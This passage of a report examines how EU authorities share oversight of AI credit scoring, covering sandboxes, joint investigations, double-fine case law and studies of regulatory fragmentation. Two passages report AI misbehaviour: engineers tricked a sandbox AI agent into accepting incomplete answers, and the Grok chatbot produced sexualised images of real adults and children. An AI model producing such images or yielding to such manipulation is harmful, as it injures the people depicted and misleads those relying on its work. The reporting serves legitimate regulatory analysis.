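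It also proposed that authorities consider, when selecting projects, which other authorities each project would need. Under the draft, they don't consider this until the plan stage, when the sandbox may already have accepted a project that depends on a data protection authority with no staff to spare.

Joining a sandbox doesn't give a bank permission to use personal data either. Article 59 of the AI Act allows developers to reuse personal data in a sandbox for certain systems in the public interest, for example in health or environmental protection, but not for credit scoring. The EDPS asked the Commission to state plainly that other projects still need a legal basis under data protection law. The bank in the example would need one before it fed old account statements into the system.

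### How far the protection from fines reaches

Under Article 57(12) of the AI Act, authorities may not fine a sandbox participant for breaching the Act if the participant keeps to the plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The participant is protected from fines under another law only if the authority responsible for that law was "actively involved" in supervising the system in the sandbox and gave guidance on how to comply, so an authority that did not take part can still impose fines.

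Suppose the financial supervisor runs the sandbox under the AI Act, and the bank does everything it has agreed to do.

| Law | What its authority did in the sandbox | Can the bank be fined? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Ran the sandbox and gave guidance | No |
| GDPR | Supervised the use of data and gave guidance | No |
| Consumer credit law | Attended meetings but gave no guidance | Yes |
| Prudential banking law | Took no part | Yes |
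| Equality law | Took no part | Yes, where national law provides for fines |

A bank may overlook the third row if its AI Act authority is also its conduct supervisor. Advice from that body about human oversight under the AI Act is not guidance on consumer credit law, even if the same official handles both. The bank should ask for the plan to name each law in scope. Under the Commission's draft, participants remain responsible for complying with EU law that no authority supervises in the sandbox.

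The protection covers only administrative fines. An authority can still order the bank to change the system or stop using it, and an applicant whom the system wrongly refuses during a live test can still claim damages under ordinary liability law.

The drafting leaves several things open:

- **Other countries' authorities.** If one data protection authority has given guidance, Article 57(12) rules out fines "regarding that law", without saying whose. Read literally, this would also stop a data protection authority in another country that had never heard of the project.
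- **Conduct after the exit.** The article gives no end date for the protection. It most sensibly covers what the firm did under the plan, since the authority hasn't supervised anything that came later.
- **Existing providers.** The condition about following the plan mentions only "prospective providers". The Commission's draft also admits systems that are already on the market but due for a substantial change. Their providers would want the authority to confirm that the protection covers them.
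- **The GDPR.** Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves data protection law unaffected, apart from listed exceptions, and Article 57(12) is not among them. A data protection authority that regretted its advice could argue that its power to fine had survived.

A court would probably try to give Article 57(12) some effect under the GDPR, because otherwise the provision's last sentence would lose much of its purpose. Until a court rules, the bank is safest if it gets written guidance from every authority that could fine it.

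### A deadline that falls close to the high-risk duties

Each EU country must have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than first planned, though countries can share one. The duties on credit scoring begin four months after that deadline, according to the timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated this October. A bank that applied on the day of the deadline might not get an answer until early November, which would leave it a month to agree on a plan and test its system before the duties started. Sandboxes that open at the deadline will therefore be more useful for later products than for preparing existing ones.

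Sandbox guidance may matter more than expected because technical standards are late. The European Parliamentary Research Service counted one harmonised standard for high-risk systems published by October, which covers quality management. Providers still have no such standard for human oversight or bias, so an authority's written view on a specific system could be the best evidence available.

The Commission's implementing act is late as well. Comments on the draft closed in January 2026, but the Commission had not adopted it when the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) appeared in April. The draft predates the July amendments, so it gives the old deadline and lacks the new rules on governance.

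The AI Office may now set up a sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies. The amended Act doesn't oblige it to do so and gives no date, though CMS expected the sandbox to open from 2028. A bank's own scoring system would not qualify, but an AI company that builds a scoring system on its own model and sells it to banks could apply. The AI Office would have to work closely with other authorities if the project also covered the GDPR or consumer credit law. Involving the financial supervisors of the likely customers would also be wise, since they will oversee how banks use the product.

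EU countries have also agreed on common principles for all kinds of sandboxes, but the principles are a recommendation, so a country can ignore them. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that agreements on cross-border sandboxes should set out how the authorities share responsibilities. The Commission's September proposal for the principles looks like a modest exercise in coordination, but Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

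### What regulators have tried

EUSAiR, an EU-funded project that helps countries develop AI sandboxes, has worked through the closest match to the refused loan, but only on paper. It identified who should supervise a system that assesses creditworthiness: the authority running the sandbox, the banking authority and, where personal data are at risk, the data protection authority (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026, *MARLA*). The list doesn't include the equality body. EUSAiR ran no pilot with several sectoral authorities, so it didn't test whether these three could agree on a plan or how long that would take.

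EUSAiR ran a pilot with Covenance, an Italian start-up whose AI agent helps companies write data protection impact assessments. The relevant national authority was absent, so the project's legal experts played its part. Engineers from a Luxembourg research institute tested the system in English, Italian and French. They also tried to trick the agent into accepting incomplete answers, and at first it was vulnerable. Covenance added safeguards and promised to test the agent in every language it would operate in.

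The product was about the GDPR, but no GDPR experts took part in the assessment, so the engineers had to write the test cases themselves and assume what a correct answer was. Covenance also paid the full cost of running its model during the tests, which limited their scale. Buscemi and colleagues warn that sandbox evidence could be skewed towards what well-funded firms can afford to test. Their account comes partly from people who did the testing, and they do not claim that the sandbox produced a better result than the company would have reached alone.

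In 2025, Germany's Bundesnetzagentur simulated a sandbox with the federal data protection commissioner and the digital ministry of the state of Hesse. This let an AI regulator and a data protection authority rehearse a joint procedure before the law required one. However, no fines or exit report were at stake in the simulation, and the two authorities are most likely to differ on these points.

Spain went further by working with real products. Its digital ministry opened a call for applications in December 2024 and chose 12 high-risk systems in April 2025, from areas such as essential services, employment and biometrics. Participants worked on guidance with outside experts and bodies likely to become national AI authorities, and AESIA, the Spanish AI agency, published 16 guides in December 2025. Companies outside the sandbox can also use the guides, which may prove more valuable than the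 help participants received. The guides don't bind any authority. The work also ended before the high-risk duties applied, so no regulator has yet had to decide whether following a guide is enough to meet them.

In the United Kingdom, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum offered advice but not supervised testing. Its AI and Digital Hub opened in April 2024 as a year-long pilot with about £2 million of government money. The hub took questions about new products when the questions concerned at least two of the forum's four members. A lender could ask how to explain an AI-assisted loan refusal and get a joint reply from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office. The forum also published anonymised case studies for others to use.

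The reply was informal and left each regulator free to take a different view in an investigation. It also couldn't cover discrimination law or a bank's soundness, which are outside the members' remits. The forum followed the pilot with a hub organised around themes, starting with AI agents. Such a hub costs less per firm than a sandbox, and Buscemi and colleagues cite earlier research on financial technology which found that hubs may provide many of the benefits people credit to sandboxes. That is plausible for legal questions, but nobody runs the AI system in a hub, so a hub can't reveal that a scoring system refuses too many people with foreign surnames.

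**Hong Kong.** The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises banks, opened a sandbox for generative AI in August 2024 with Cyberport, a government-owned technology park. The first round had 15 uses of AI from 10 banks, mainly in risk management, fraud prevention and customer service. The second had 27 from 20 banks, chosen from more than 60 proposals. Cyberport supplied computing power, the lack of which had held back testing at Covenance. The Monetary Authority gave feedback and published practical lessons.

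The first two rounds had one financial supervisor, which may have let them grow quickly. In 2026, the regulators of securities, insurance and pensions joined an expanded version of the sandbox. All four oversee finance, so it is better evidence of how authorities with similar aims can share a testing programme than of how a banking supervisor and a privacy regulator would resolve a disagreement.

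### Who gains from early advice

The main benefit of a joint sandbox is that the authorities can raise objections before launch. If the data protection authority objects to the use of account statements while the system is still in development, the bank can remove some of the data in a few days. After launch, it might have to retrain the model, review old refusals and explain itself to two authorities. Disagreements between the authorities are also easier to resolve at this stage, because neither has published a decision that it feels obliged to defend.

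Sandboxes give regulators access to systems they would otherwise see only after a complaint, but the evidence that they use this knowledge well is thin. Buscemi and colleagues cite a 2025 review by the legal scholar Hilary Allen of ten years of financial sandboxes, which found little evidence that benefits to participants improved the wider regulatory system. The benefits to participants are easier to find. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements estimated that firms that entered the UK's financial sandbox raised about 15% more capital over the next two years. Investors may have treated admission as a mark of quality, but the extra capital doesn't show how the firms' customers fared.

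Under the AI Act, a sandbox exit report becomes public only if the provider and the authority both agree. Other banks could learn most from failed projects, but the providers of those projects have the most reason to refuse. The authorities must publish annual reports, or summaries of them, and these could describe failed projects without naming the firm.

The number of places is a harder limit. A programme like Spain's, with 12 systems across all high-risk uses, may have room for only one or two lenders at a time. In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025) names capacity, coordination and attractiveness to providers as three challenges. These are in tension because each extra authority makes the advice more complete and the protection from fines wider, but also takes more officials' time and makes meetings harder to schedule.

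Selection also gives regulators an unrepresentative sample. A bank that volunteers for scrutiny is probably more careful than one that stays away, and a system chosen for its novelty may be unlike most systems that decide on loans. The European Parliamentary Research Service adds that providers might choose a less strict sandbox. They have an incentive to do so because participation has the same legal effects everywhere in the EU, and a country that wants to attract AI companies has some reason to be lenient.

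Regulators may also become invested in a product they helped to shape. Article 57(11) requires authorities to use their discretion in sandboxes with the aim of supporting innovation. If the financial supervisor had advised that two minutes per file was enough for a loan officer to check a score, it could not later find the oversight inadequate without criticising its own advice. Involving several authorities reduces this risk only if one of them is prepared to object. The financial supervisor could also assign the later inspection to staff who had no part in the sandbox, but a small authority may not have enough people who understand credit models to do both.

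With so few places, authorities would do best to choose projects that raise questions where two laws are in tension and many firms need an answer. One example is how much data on ethnic origin a bank may use to test its credit scoring for bias. The data protection authority and the market surveillance authority could watch one lender run the test, agree in writing on how much data was "strictly necessary", and publish their reasoning for the banks that did not get a place.

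## Joint inspections, parallel investigations and double fines

Once an AI system is in use, authorities can investigate it with one team or open separate cases. Financial supervisors have standing joint teams, but those teams deal only with financial law. Authorities that enforce different laws usually investigate on their own, even when the company and the events are the same. The company may then have to answer similar questions several times and may be fined twice for the same conduct.

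### Joint teams and who directs them

The European Central Bank (ECB) has a joint supervisory team for each large bank it supervises directly. Members come from the ECB and from national supervisors in the countries where the bank operates. Each national supervisor appoints its own members, but the ECB decides the team's makeup and can ask for different members. An ECB coordinator, usually from outside the bank's home country, directs the work, and the national members must follow the coordinator's instructions.

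The team prepares decisions, the ECB's Supervisory Board approves them in draft, and the Governing Council adopts them if it does not object within a period of at most ten working days. For an on-site inspection, the ECB appoints a separate team, whose head is responsible for the report. A bank that runs its credit scoring from Paris could therefore have French, Belgian and Spanish supervisors examining its models together and still receive a single binding decision.

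The arrangement depends heavily on the national supervisors. In 2016, the European Court of Auditors found that the ECB had too little control over the composition and skills of its teams, because national supervisors supplied so many of the staff.

Under DORA, each critical supplier has a joint examination team that assists the lead overseer. Its members come from the EU's three financial agencies and the national supervisors of the supplier's customers, and someone from the lead overseer's staff coordinates them. The lead overseer adopts its recommendations within three months of finishing an inspection.

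| Joint work | Who appoints the members | Who directs the work | Who issues the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB joint supervisory team | The ECB and national banking supervisors, from their own staff | An ECB coordinator | The ECB, in decisions that bind the bank |
| DORA joint examination team | The EU's financial agencies and national authorities, from their own staff | A coordinator from the lead overseer's staff | The lead overseer, in recommendations that do not bind the supplier |
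| AI Act joint investigation | Not specified | Not specified, though the AI Office supports coordination | Not specified, so each authority keeps its own powers |

DORA lets the cybersecurity authority responsible for a supplier join the examination team. Neither kind of team has a place for a data protection authority or an equality body. If an ECB team noticed that a bank's scoring system refused unusually many applicants with foreign surnames, it could ask whether the model was sound but could not rule on discrimination.

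### Joint investigations under the AI Act

Article 74(11) of the AI Act, reproduced in *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market*, lets market surveillance authorities and the European Commission propose joint investigations into categories of high-risk systems "found to present a serious risk across two or more Member States". The AI Office must help coordinate these investigations.

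This is a much weaker arrangement than a standing team. An authority can decline a proposal, and the AI Office can't direct the authorities that accept. Joint work also can't begin until somebody has found a serious risk, although finding such risks is a large part of an investigation's purpose. A lender that operates in one country would almost never qualify, but a vendor whose scoring product caused the same harm in Spain and Poland might, if both countries' authorities noticed the harm and compared their results.

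As of early December 2026, authorities do not appear to have opened any joint investigation under Article 74(11). They have had little reason to, because the European Parliament and Council postponed both the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the duties that apply to those systems. For credit scoring, the delay lasts until December 2027. The EU's general market surveillance regulation requires authorities to publish their agreements on joint activities, so outsiders should be able to see when authorities first use the power.

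Even then, only market surveillance authorities and the Commission could take part as investigators under Article 74(11). A data protection authority would still have to open its own case and make its own requests for documents.

### Two Finnish rulings on one lender

Two Finnish authorities ruled about a year apart on the credit scoring of Svea Ekonomi, a Swedish finance company. In July 2015, a man in his thirties from a sparsely populated part of Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit, and Svea refused him. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, he asked Svea to justify the refusal. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman later took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal.

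*Algorithms in credit scoring*, a summary by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports that the credit score used gender, age, language and place of residence. Svea had not assessed the applicant's own finances. The tribunal held that this was direct multiple discrimination, because the grounds worked against him in combination. It prohibited Svea from repeating the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000, payable only if the company disobeyed. Equinet adds that the ombudsman described the ruling as the first legal decision on discrimination in automated lending.

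AlgorithmWatch dates the ruling to April 2018. EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* gives a more precise date, 21 March 2018, and the tribunal's decision number, 216/2017.

The data protection case came from a different customer, an 83-year-old man who had also wanted building supplies. Svea refused him credit by telephone. When he asked for his data and an explanation, the company refused, saying its automated decisions were a trade secret, according to GDPR Register. He complained to the Data Protection Ombudsman, which is separate from the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman.

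The ombudsman's office ordered Svea to change how it processed personal data when assessing creditworthiness. Svea also had to explain to the man the logic of the automated decision, its role in the refusal and its consequences for him. According to Aphaia, a data protection consultancy, the ombudsman also rejected the use of a categorical upper age limit, which did not fit the definition of credit information in Finland's Credit Information Act. Global Data Review reported the order on 5 April 2019 in *Finnish authority rules on automated decision making*.

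The two rulings were compatible. The tribunal stopped Svea from scoring people by group, and the Data Protection Ombudsman made it explain its decisions. Applicants need both protections, because someone who can't find out which factors lowered their score will struggle to show that one of them was discriminatory. Neither authority punished Svea for what it had already done, so double punishment was not an issue.

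The tribunal and the Data Protection Ombudsman both objected to how Svea used age, but the ombudsman did so a year later. Acting separately probably caused delay, since a joint inspection of the whole scoring method could have dealt with age once. The EDPB's notice mentions the tribunal's decision, so the ombudsman's office knew of it, but there is no sign that the two shared an investigation. It is unclear whether Svea kept the age limit after the tribunal's ruling or had refused the older man before it.

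### Four investigations of Grok

Four authorities acted within weeks of each other in investigating the same events involving Grok, a chatbot made by xAI and built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, and it produced sexualised images of adults and children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

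Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, was the first to open an investigation, into the company that runs X in Europe from Dublin (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Two weeks later, the European Commission announced a case about the risks of adding Grok to X (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), opened investigations of both X and xAI. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) followed as lead authority for X under the GDPR.

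| Authority | Case opened in 2026 | Legal basis | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 12 January | Online Safety Act, sections 9 to 12 and 20 to 22: risk assessments, safety, reporting and complaints | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| European Commission | 26 January | Digital Services Act, Articles 34, 35 and 42: assessing, reducing and reporting systemic risks | 6% of worldwide turnover |
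| ICO | 3 February | UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018: lawful, fair and transparent use of data, and safeguards in Grok's design | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | 16 February, announced the next day | GDPR, Articles 5, 6, 25 and 35: principles, lawfulness, data protection by design and impact assessment | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

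Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) is the source for the Digital Services Act articles, and DW is the source for the maximum fine under that law.

The cases overlap most on risk assessment. Ofcom is checking whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content. The Commission is checking whether X submitted a special report before adding Grok, and the Irish authority is checking whether X carried out a data protection impact assessment. Each law defines the assessment differently, but much of the evidence will be the same, namely what X's staff knew about Grok before launch and what they did about it.

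Vergnolle examined the three annual risk reports X has produced under the Digital Services Act and found that none assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so the reports should have covered it.

The best evidence of coordination comes from the UK. Ofcom and the ICO both published statements on 3 February, each referring to the other's work. The ICO said the two coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum and that it was also working with regulators abroad.

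Dividing the work between Ofcom and the ICO also covered conduct that a single investigation led by Ofcom under its own law would have missed. Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act covers images that people share on X but generally not those that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The ICO can examine how xAI used personal data when it developed Grok and offered it to the public, whether or not anyone shared the images.

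The European Commission works closely with the Irish authority responsible for the Digital Services Act, according to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*. That authority is separate from the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), whose announcement did not mention the European Commission's case. The DPC and the European Commission may well be in contact, but they have announced no joint team or common timetable.

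Results so far are modest:

- **Ofcom** announced in February that its researchers would test X and Grok with their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert. It found that some accounts without age verification could reach pornography behind X's age gates, a fault not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X corrected it. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content so that it could finish sooner. It has made no findings on whether X broke the law.
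- **The Commission** ordered X in January to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, as Creatives Unite's *The Commission Opens Official Probe Into X Over AI Chatbot's Role* reports. It had still not decided the case on 3 December, according to Vergnolle.
- **The two data protection authorities** do not appear to have published any findings.

The four authorities opened their cases within five weeks, and none had to wait for another's permission. That speed is an argument for parallel action when people are being harmed. But the cases have not yet produced a decision, and Ofcom had to drop part of its case to keep the rest manageable. No comparable joint investigation exists to show whether one team would have done better.

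The AI Act could add a fifth case. In July, the European Parliament and Council banned AI systems meant to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system not meant for this if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. It took effect in early December, so it doesn't cover the images that caused the scandal. Because X is a very large online platform, the AI Office would be in charge of enforcing the ban against Grok on X.

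Vergnolle questions whether new bans are the best answer when authorities have yet to enforce existing law vigorously. That concern is reasonable for X, but the new ban covers some apps that the Commission's case could not, because only very large platforms and search engines have a duty to assess systemic risks.

### When the law allows two fines for the same facts

Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits trying or punishing someone twice for the same offence (*ne bis in idem*). The ban covers administrative fines that are severe or punitive enough to count as criminal. Fines under the GDPR and the AI Act probably qualify because they can reach a percentage of a company's worldwide turnover. In two judgments on 22 March 2022, the CJEU explained when authorities may still act twice.

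The first judgment concerned bpost, the Belgian postal company. In 2011, Belgium's postal regulator fined it €2.3 million because its discounts disadvantaged firms that bundle other companies' mail. A Brussels court later annulled that fine in a final ruling. By then, the competition authority had also fined bpost about €37.4 million for abusing its dominant position through the same discounts.

The CJEU held that what matters is whether the facts are identical, not whether the two laws describe the offence differently. A final decision that clears a company also counts, as long as the authority or court considered the merits. Two proceedings over identical facts therefore restrict the company's right, but the restriction can be justified if:

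- the law provides for both proceedings in clear and precise rules, so that the company can foresee them and the coordination between the authorities;
- the two laws pursue different legitimate aims, so that the proceedings complement each other;
- the authorities coordinate sufficiently and act close together in time;
- the authority that acts second takes any earlier fine into account, and the total matches the seriousness of the offences.

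The *Nordzucker* judgment concerned two national authorities that enforced the same law. Two German sugar producers, Nordzucker and Südzucker, had taken part in a cartel. Germany's competition authority fined Südzucker €195.5 million, and its decision mentioned a telephone call about the Austrian market. Austria's authority then brought its own case, relying on the same call.

The CJEU held that the Austrian case could continue if the German decision had dealt only with the cartel's effects in Germany. If the German authority had also punished the effects in Austria, the facts would be identical and a second case would breach the Charter. The justification in *bpost* did not apply because both authorities applied the same ban for the same purpose.

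Italy's consumer authority fined Volkswagen €5 million in 2016 over its manipulated diesel engines. While Volkswagen was appealing, a German fine of €1 billion became final in 2018. The CJEU held in 2023 that the German fine could bar the Italian one if the facts were identical. Italy had acted first, but this did not matter because the German decision became final first and the two countries' authorities had not coordinated.

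### A GDPR fine and an AI Act fine for one scoring system

A bank with its own credit scoring system could breach both the GDPR and the AI Act, but this raises the issue of double punishment only if the same conduct breaches both.

| What the data protection authority punishes | What the market surveillance authority punishes | Same facts? |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers follow every score, so applicants get automated decisions without the required safeguards | The same officers lack the time and training to oversee the system | Probably |
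| The bank withholds an explanation of a refusal | The bank withholds the explanation that the AI Act requires for the same refusal | Probably |
| The bank keeps a debt on file that one applicant has already paid | The system makes too many errors across all applicants | No |

Both fines can stand in full in the last row, but the first row is a harder case. Suppose that in 2029 the bank has a turnover of €10 billion and gives its loan officers two minutes per file. The data protection authority fines the bank €40 million, and the decision becomes final. The market surveillance authority then wants to fine it for poor human oversight during the same months.

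The CJEU would probably treat the aims of the GDPR and the AI Act as complementary, as it was ready to do with postal regulation and competition law. The GDPR protects control over personal data, and the AI Act regulates how firms design and use a type of system. The bank could still argue, with some force, that both laws have the same aim because they protect people's fundamental rights.

A bank can also foresee being fined twice. Under Article 99(7) of the AI Act, authorities are to consider fines that others have already imposed under different laws for the same act or omission. The European Parliament and Council repeat the point for systems on very large platforms in recital 32 of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which says that authorities should exchange views regularly and take earlier final fines for the same conduct into account so that the total is proportionate.

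The CJEU gave no formula for the reduction. The market surveillance authority should decide what the bank's conduct as a whole deserves and subtract the €40 million already imposed. If it decides on €55 million, it can fine the bank €15 million. It shouldn't automatically add the €30 million it might think poor oversight alone deserves, which would bring the total to €70 million. The legal maximums for this bank, €400 million and €300 million, are far too high to determine the amount.

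Coordination is the condition most likely to fail. If the two authorities never contacted each other, or one acted six years after the other, the later fine would be vulnerable to challenge. As the Volkswagen case shows, the authority that loses its fine may not be the one that caused the delay. The authorities would do well to agree at the start which facts each will cover and roughly when each expects to decide, and to record that agreement.

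*Nordzucker* would apply if the Belgian and Spanish market surveillance authorities both fined the bank under the AI Act. Each could punish the harm to applicants in its own country. But if one authority's final decision covered the harm in both countries, the other could not fine the bank again for the same facts, even by a small amount.

The Charter limits punishment but allows measures that only correct a problem. After a final GDPR fine, the market surveillance authority can still order the bank to give its officers more time or to stop using the system. The prudential supervisor can require more capital to cover the risk, and refused applicants can claim compensation. Such measures will often matter more than the size of the second fine to people the bank might refuse in future.

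In the Grok cases, the *bpost* conditions could apply if both the Commission and the Irish Data Protection Commission fined X over the same conduct. They do not protect X from fines by Ofcom or the ICO, since the Charter no longer applies in the UK. DW reports that the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act in December 2025. That fine was for breaching transparency rules, so it should not reduce a later fine over Grok.

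Criminal law can also overlap with the AI Act. Someone who uses an AI system to make sexual images of a child could face both criminal prosecution and an AI Act penalty under the new ban. According to recital 15, countries must respect the rule against double punishment if the AI Act penalty is criminal in nature.

### Evidence that an authority can't simply reuse

Sharing files would make coordination between authorities easier, but Recital 32 limits this for AI systems that are, or are part of, very large platforms and search engines. Authorities may use information obtained under the Digital Services Act to enforce the AI Act only if the company agrees, and the same applies in the other direction.

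If the AI Office wanted to check whether Grok now complies with the ban on sexualised images, it would need X's consent to use the Commission's existing file on X. Otherwise, it would have to request the documents again under the AI Act. Officials enforcing the Digital Services Act may ask the AI Office for its opinion on whether a ban applies, but giving that opinion does not allow the AI Office to use their file as evidence in an AI Act case.

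The limit protects companies from having answers they gave for one purpose used in a different case. It also makes duplicate requests more likely and is in tension with the CJEU's demand for coordination. A recital is not binding by itself, but Article 75a(8) of the amended AI Act already restricts the use of information the AI Office gathers with its investigative powers to the purposes of that Act.

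Most credit scoring falls outside recital 32, because a bank's own website is not a very large platform. A bank would be affected if a large marketplace built the bank's scoring system into its checkout. The bank would then have to choose between letting the authorities share one set of answers and keeping the cases separate and answering twice. If it chose to answer twice, it could hardly complain later about the duplication, though it could still insist that the second authority take the first fine into account.

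## What supervision by several authorities costs and what it catches

A bank that answers two authorities separately pays for the duplicated work, but the second authority may find a fault that the first missed. Economists have measured some of the costs of overlap for American companies, though not for AI. The benefits are harder to measure, because a fault an authority catches early leaves little evidence.

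### Costs that a single authority would not remove

The cost of overlap is whatever would disappear if one authority enforced every law that applies to the bank's scoring system. Any cost that remained would come from the laws themselves.

| What the bank pays for | Would the cost remain with one authority? |
|---|---|
| Testing the scoring system for ethnic bias | Yes |
| Training loan officers to question a score | Yes |
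| Sending the same technical documentation to two authorities | No |
| Satisfying two views of how much sensitive data a bias test needs | Mostly no, though departments of one authority can also disagree |
| Removing postcodes that the bank's capital model relies on | Yes, because the laws have different aims |

Most published figures on the cost of AI regulation mix the cost of the rules themselves with the cost of having several authorities enforce them. For example, banks may say in a survey that data protection law holds them back, but that doesn't show they would save anything if their financial supervisor enforced that law instead.

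### US companies under several federal agencies

Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, built a measure of how many federal agencies regulate the same topic and how evenly they share it. It has three steps:

1. The economists took the text of the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, from 1994 to 2019. Software sorted its contents into 100 topics, such as endangered species or health insurance.
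2. For each topic and year, they worked out what share of the words each agency had written, squared the shares, added them up and subtracted the total from 1. A topic that belongs to one agency scores 0. If one agency writes 75% and another 25%, the score is 1 − (0.5625 + 0.0625), or 0.375.
3. They ran the same software on companies' annual reports and used each topic's share of a report as its weight. A company that devotes 60% of its report to a topic scoring 0.9 and 40% to one scoring 0.4 has a fragmentation of 0.7.

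Nuclear materials and aircraft inspection score between 0.34 and 0.38, and freedom of information scores about 0.95. Financial companies deal with few topics, but several agencies tend to regulate each topic.

The published version, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025), covers 60,573 company-years. The economists compared each company with itself over time and with others in its industry in the same year. They also controlled for the amount of regulation to isolate the effect of dividing it among agencies. The working paper gives the effects below for a rise of one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure typically varies.

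| Outcome in the following year | Change after a typical rise in fragmentation |
|---|---|
| Overhead costs relative to assets | Up by 3.8% of a standard deviation |
| Productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) | Down by 3.2% of a standard deviation |
| Return on assets | Down by 4.7% to 5.0% of a standard deviation |
| Sales growth | 4.2% slower |
| Asset growth | 5.7% slower |
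| Close competitors on the stock market | 6.1 fewer, where the median company has 26 |

The working paper's coefficients imply that overhead rises by about 1% of assets, or $10 million a year for a company with $1 billion in assets. That figure doesn't apply to banks, whose assets are mostly loans. Companies also hired more people, perhaps to deal with the extra agencies. The published version found that small companies were more likely to leave the industry. A small vendor of scoring software would also have to spread the cost of dealing with several authorities over few customers.

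Kalmenovitz and colleagues attribute the burden partly to duplication but more to inconsistent requirements. Their evidence comes from documents that agencies wrote together, which are unlikely to contradict each other. The effect on overhead was about a fifth smaller for companies that deal mostly with jointly regulated topics (a coefficient of 0.432, against 0.545). This supports writing guidance jointly, as the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board are doing for the AI Act and the GDPR, though such coordination might leave most of the cost in place.

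To test for other explanations, the economists excluded companies whose business had changed sharply, and they matched companies with random topics to check that the pattern disappeared. No sudden reform was large enough to serve as a natural experiment, so the results are strong correlations, and something the controls missed could still explain part of them.

The study measures the costs of fragmented regulation but not how much pollution, fraud or discrimination the additional agencies prevented. Kalmenovitz and colleagues say that it doesn't settle whether federal regulation works. They found that companies facing more fragmentation spend less on lobbying, probably because they no longer know which agency to lobby. That could make regulators harder to capture. In the published version, they also found that federal employees win more promotions when their agency expands into topics outside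 its core expertise, so some overlap may serve officials' careers.

Later work on the same idea suggests that fragmentation can have benefits. *Spillovers from Regulatory Fragmentation* (2024) found that US companies exposed to more agencies pay higher effective tax rates. This may be because one agency's scrutiny makes it harder to hide things from another, or because these companies have less time for tax planning. *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes a study in which fragmentation stopped marginal deals but also acted as a screen.

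None of this is evidence about AI. The data end in 2019 and leave out state regulators. The measure also doesn't separate agencies that write rules from agencies that enforce them, whereas in the loan case the same EU legislators wrote both the GDPR and the AI Act. It can't show what the bank would save if one of its five authorities disappeared.

### One bank, examined by two supervisors in turn

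*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) comes closer to isolating the effect of the enforcer, because it compares how two supervisors applying the same rules treat the same American bank. It uses a rotation in which a state supervisor and a federal agency take turns examining many state-chartered banks. The law fixes the order, so a bank can't arrange for the more lenient examiner to come in a bad year.

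According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 at state banks with less than $10 billion in assets. Examiners visited every 12 or 18 months and rated banks from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure). The main sample included only banks rated 3 or better, but Amit Seru, one of the economists, said the results also held when they included weaker banks.

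Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, according to the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators*. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported more bad loans, higher capital ratios and lower profits under federal examiners. The banks' borrowers had presumably not changed between visits, so tougher examiners most likely made banks admit losses sooner.

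Bank failures were more common in states whose supervisors were lenient by federal standards. This fits the idea that leniency delays repairs, but the rotation doesn't prove it, since states also differ in many other ways. The 2012 draft attributed some of the leniency to regulatory capture, meaning that supervisors had grown too close to the banks. The version published in 2014 gave more weight to local economic conditions and, to some extent, supervisors' resources, and found no support for self-interest as an explanation.

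The study is often cited against overlap, because banks had to adjust to a different standard at every visit. It also supports having a second examiner, because the federal examiners found problems that the state had let pass. Which point matters more depends on what alternating examinations are compared with. If, for illustration, federal examiners notice 80% of serious problems and state examiners 40%, then alternating between them misses 40% on average. That is better than relying on the state alone, which misses 60%, but worse than the federal agency alone, which misses 20%. If both examined the bank every time and judged independently, they would together miss 12% (0.2 × 0.6).

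The comparison covers solvency ratings, not AI systems, and the supervisors in it applied the same rules. If a data protection authority is stricter about the bank's scoring system than the financial supervisor, the reason may simply be that the law it enforces requires more. Enforcement of the AI Act in different countries is a better parallel. Spanish and Polish market surveillance authorities will enforce the same duties on the same vendor's product, and the American results suggest that identical wording won't make them equally strict.

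### What the Commission expected the amendments to save

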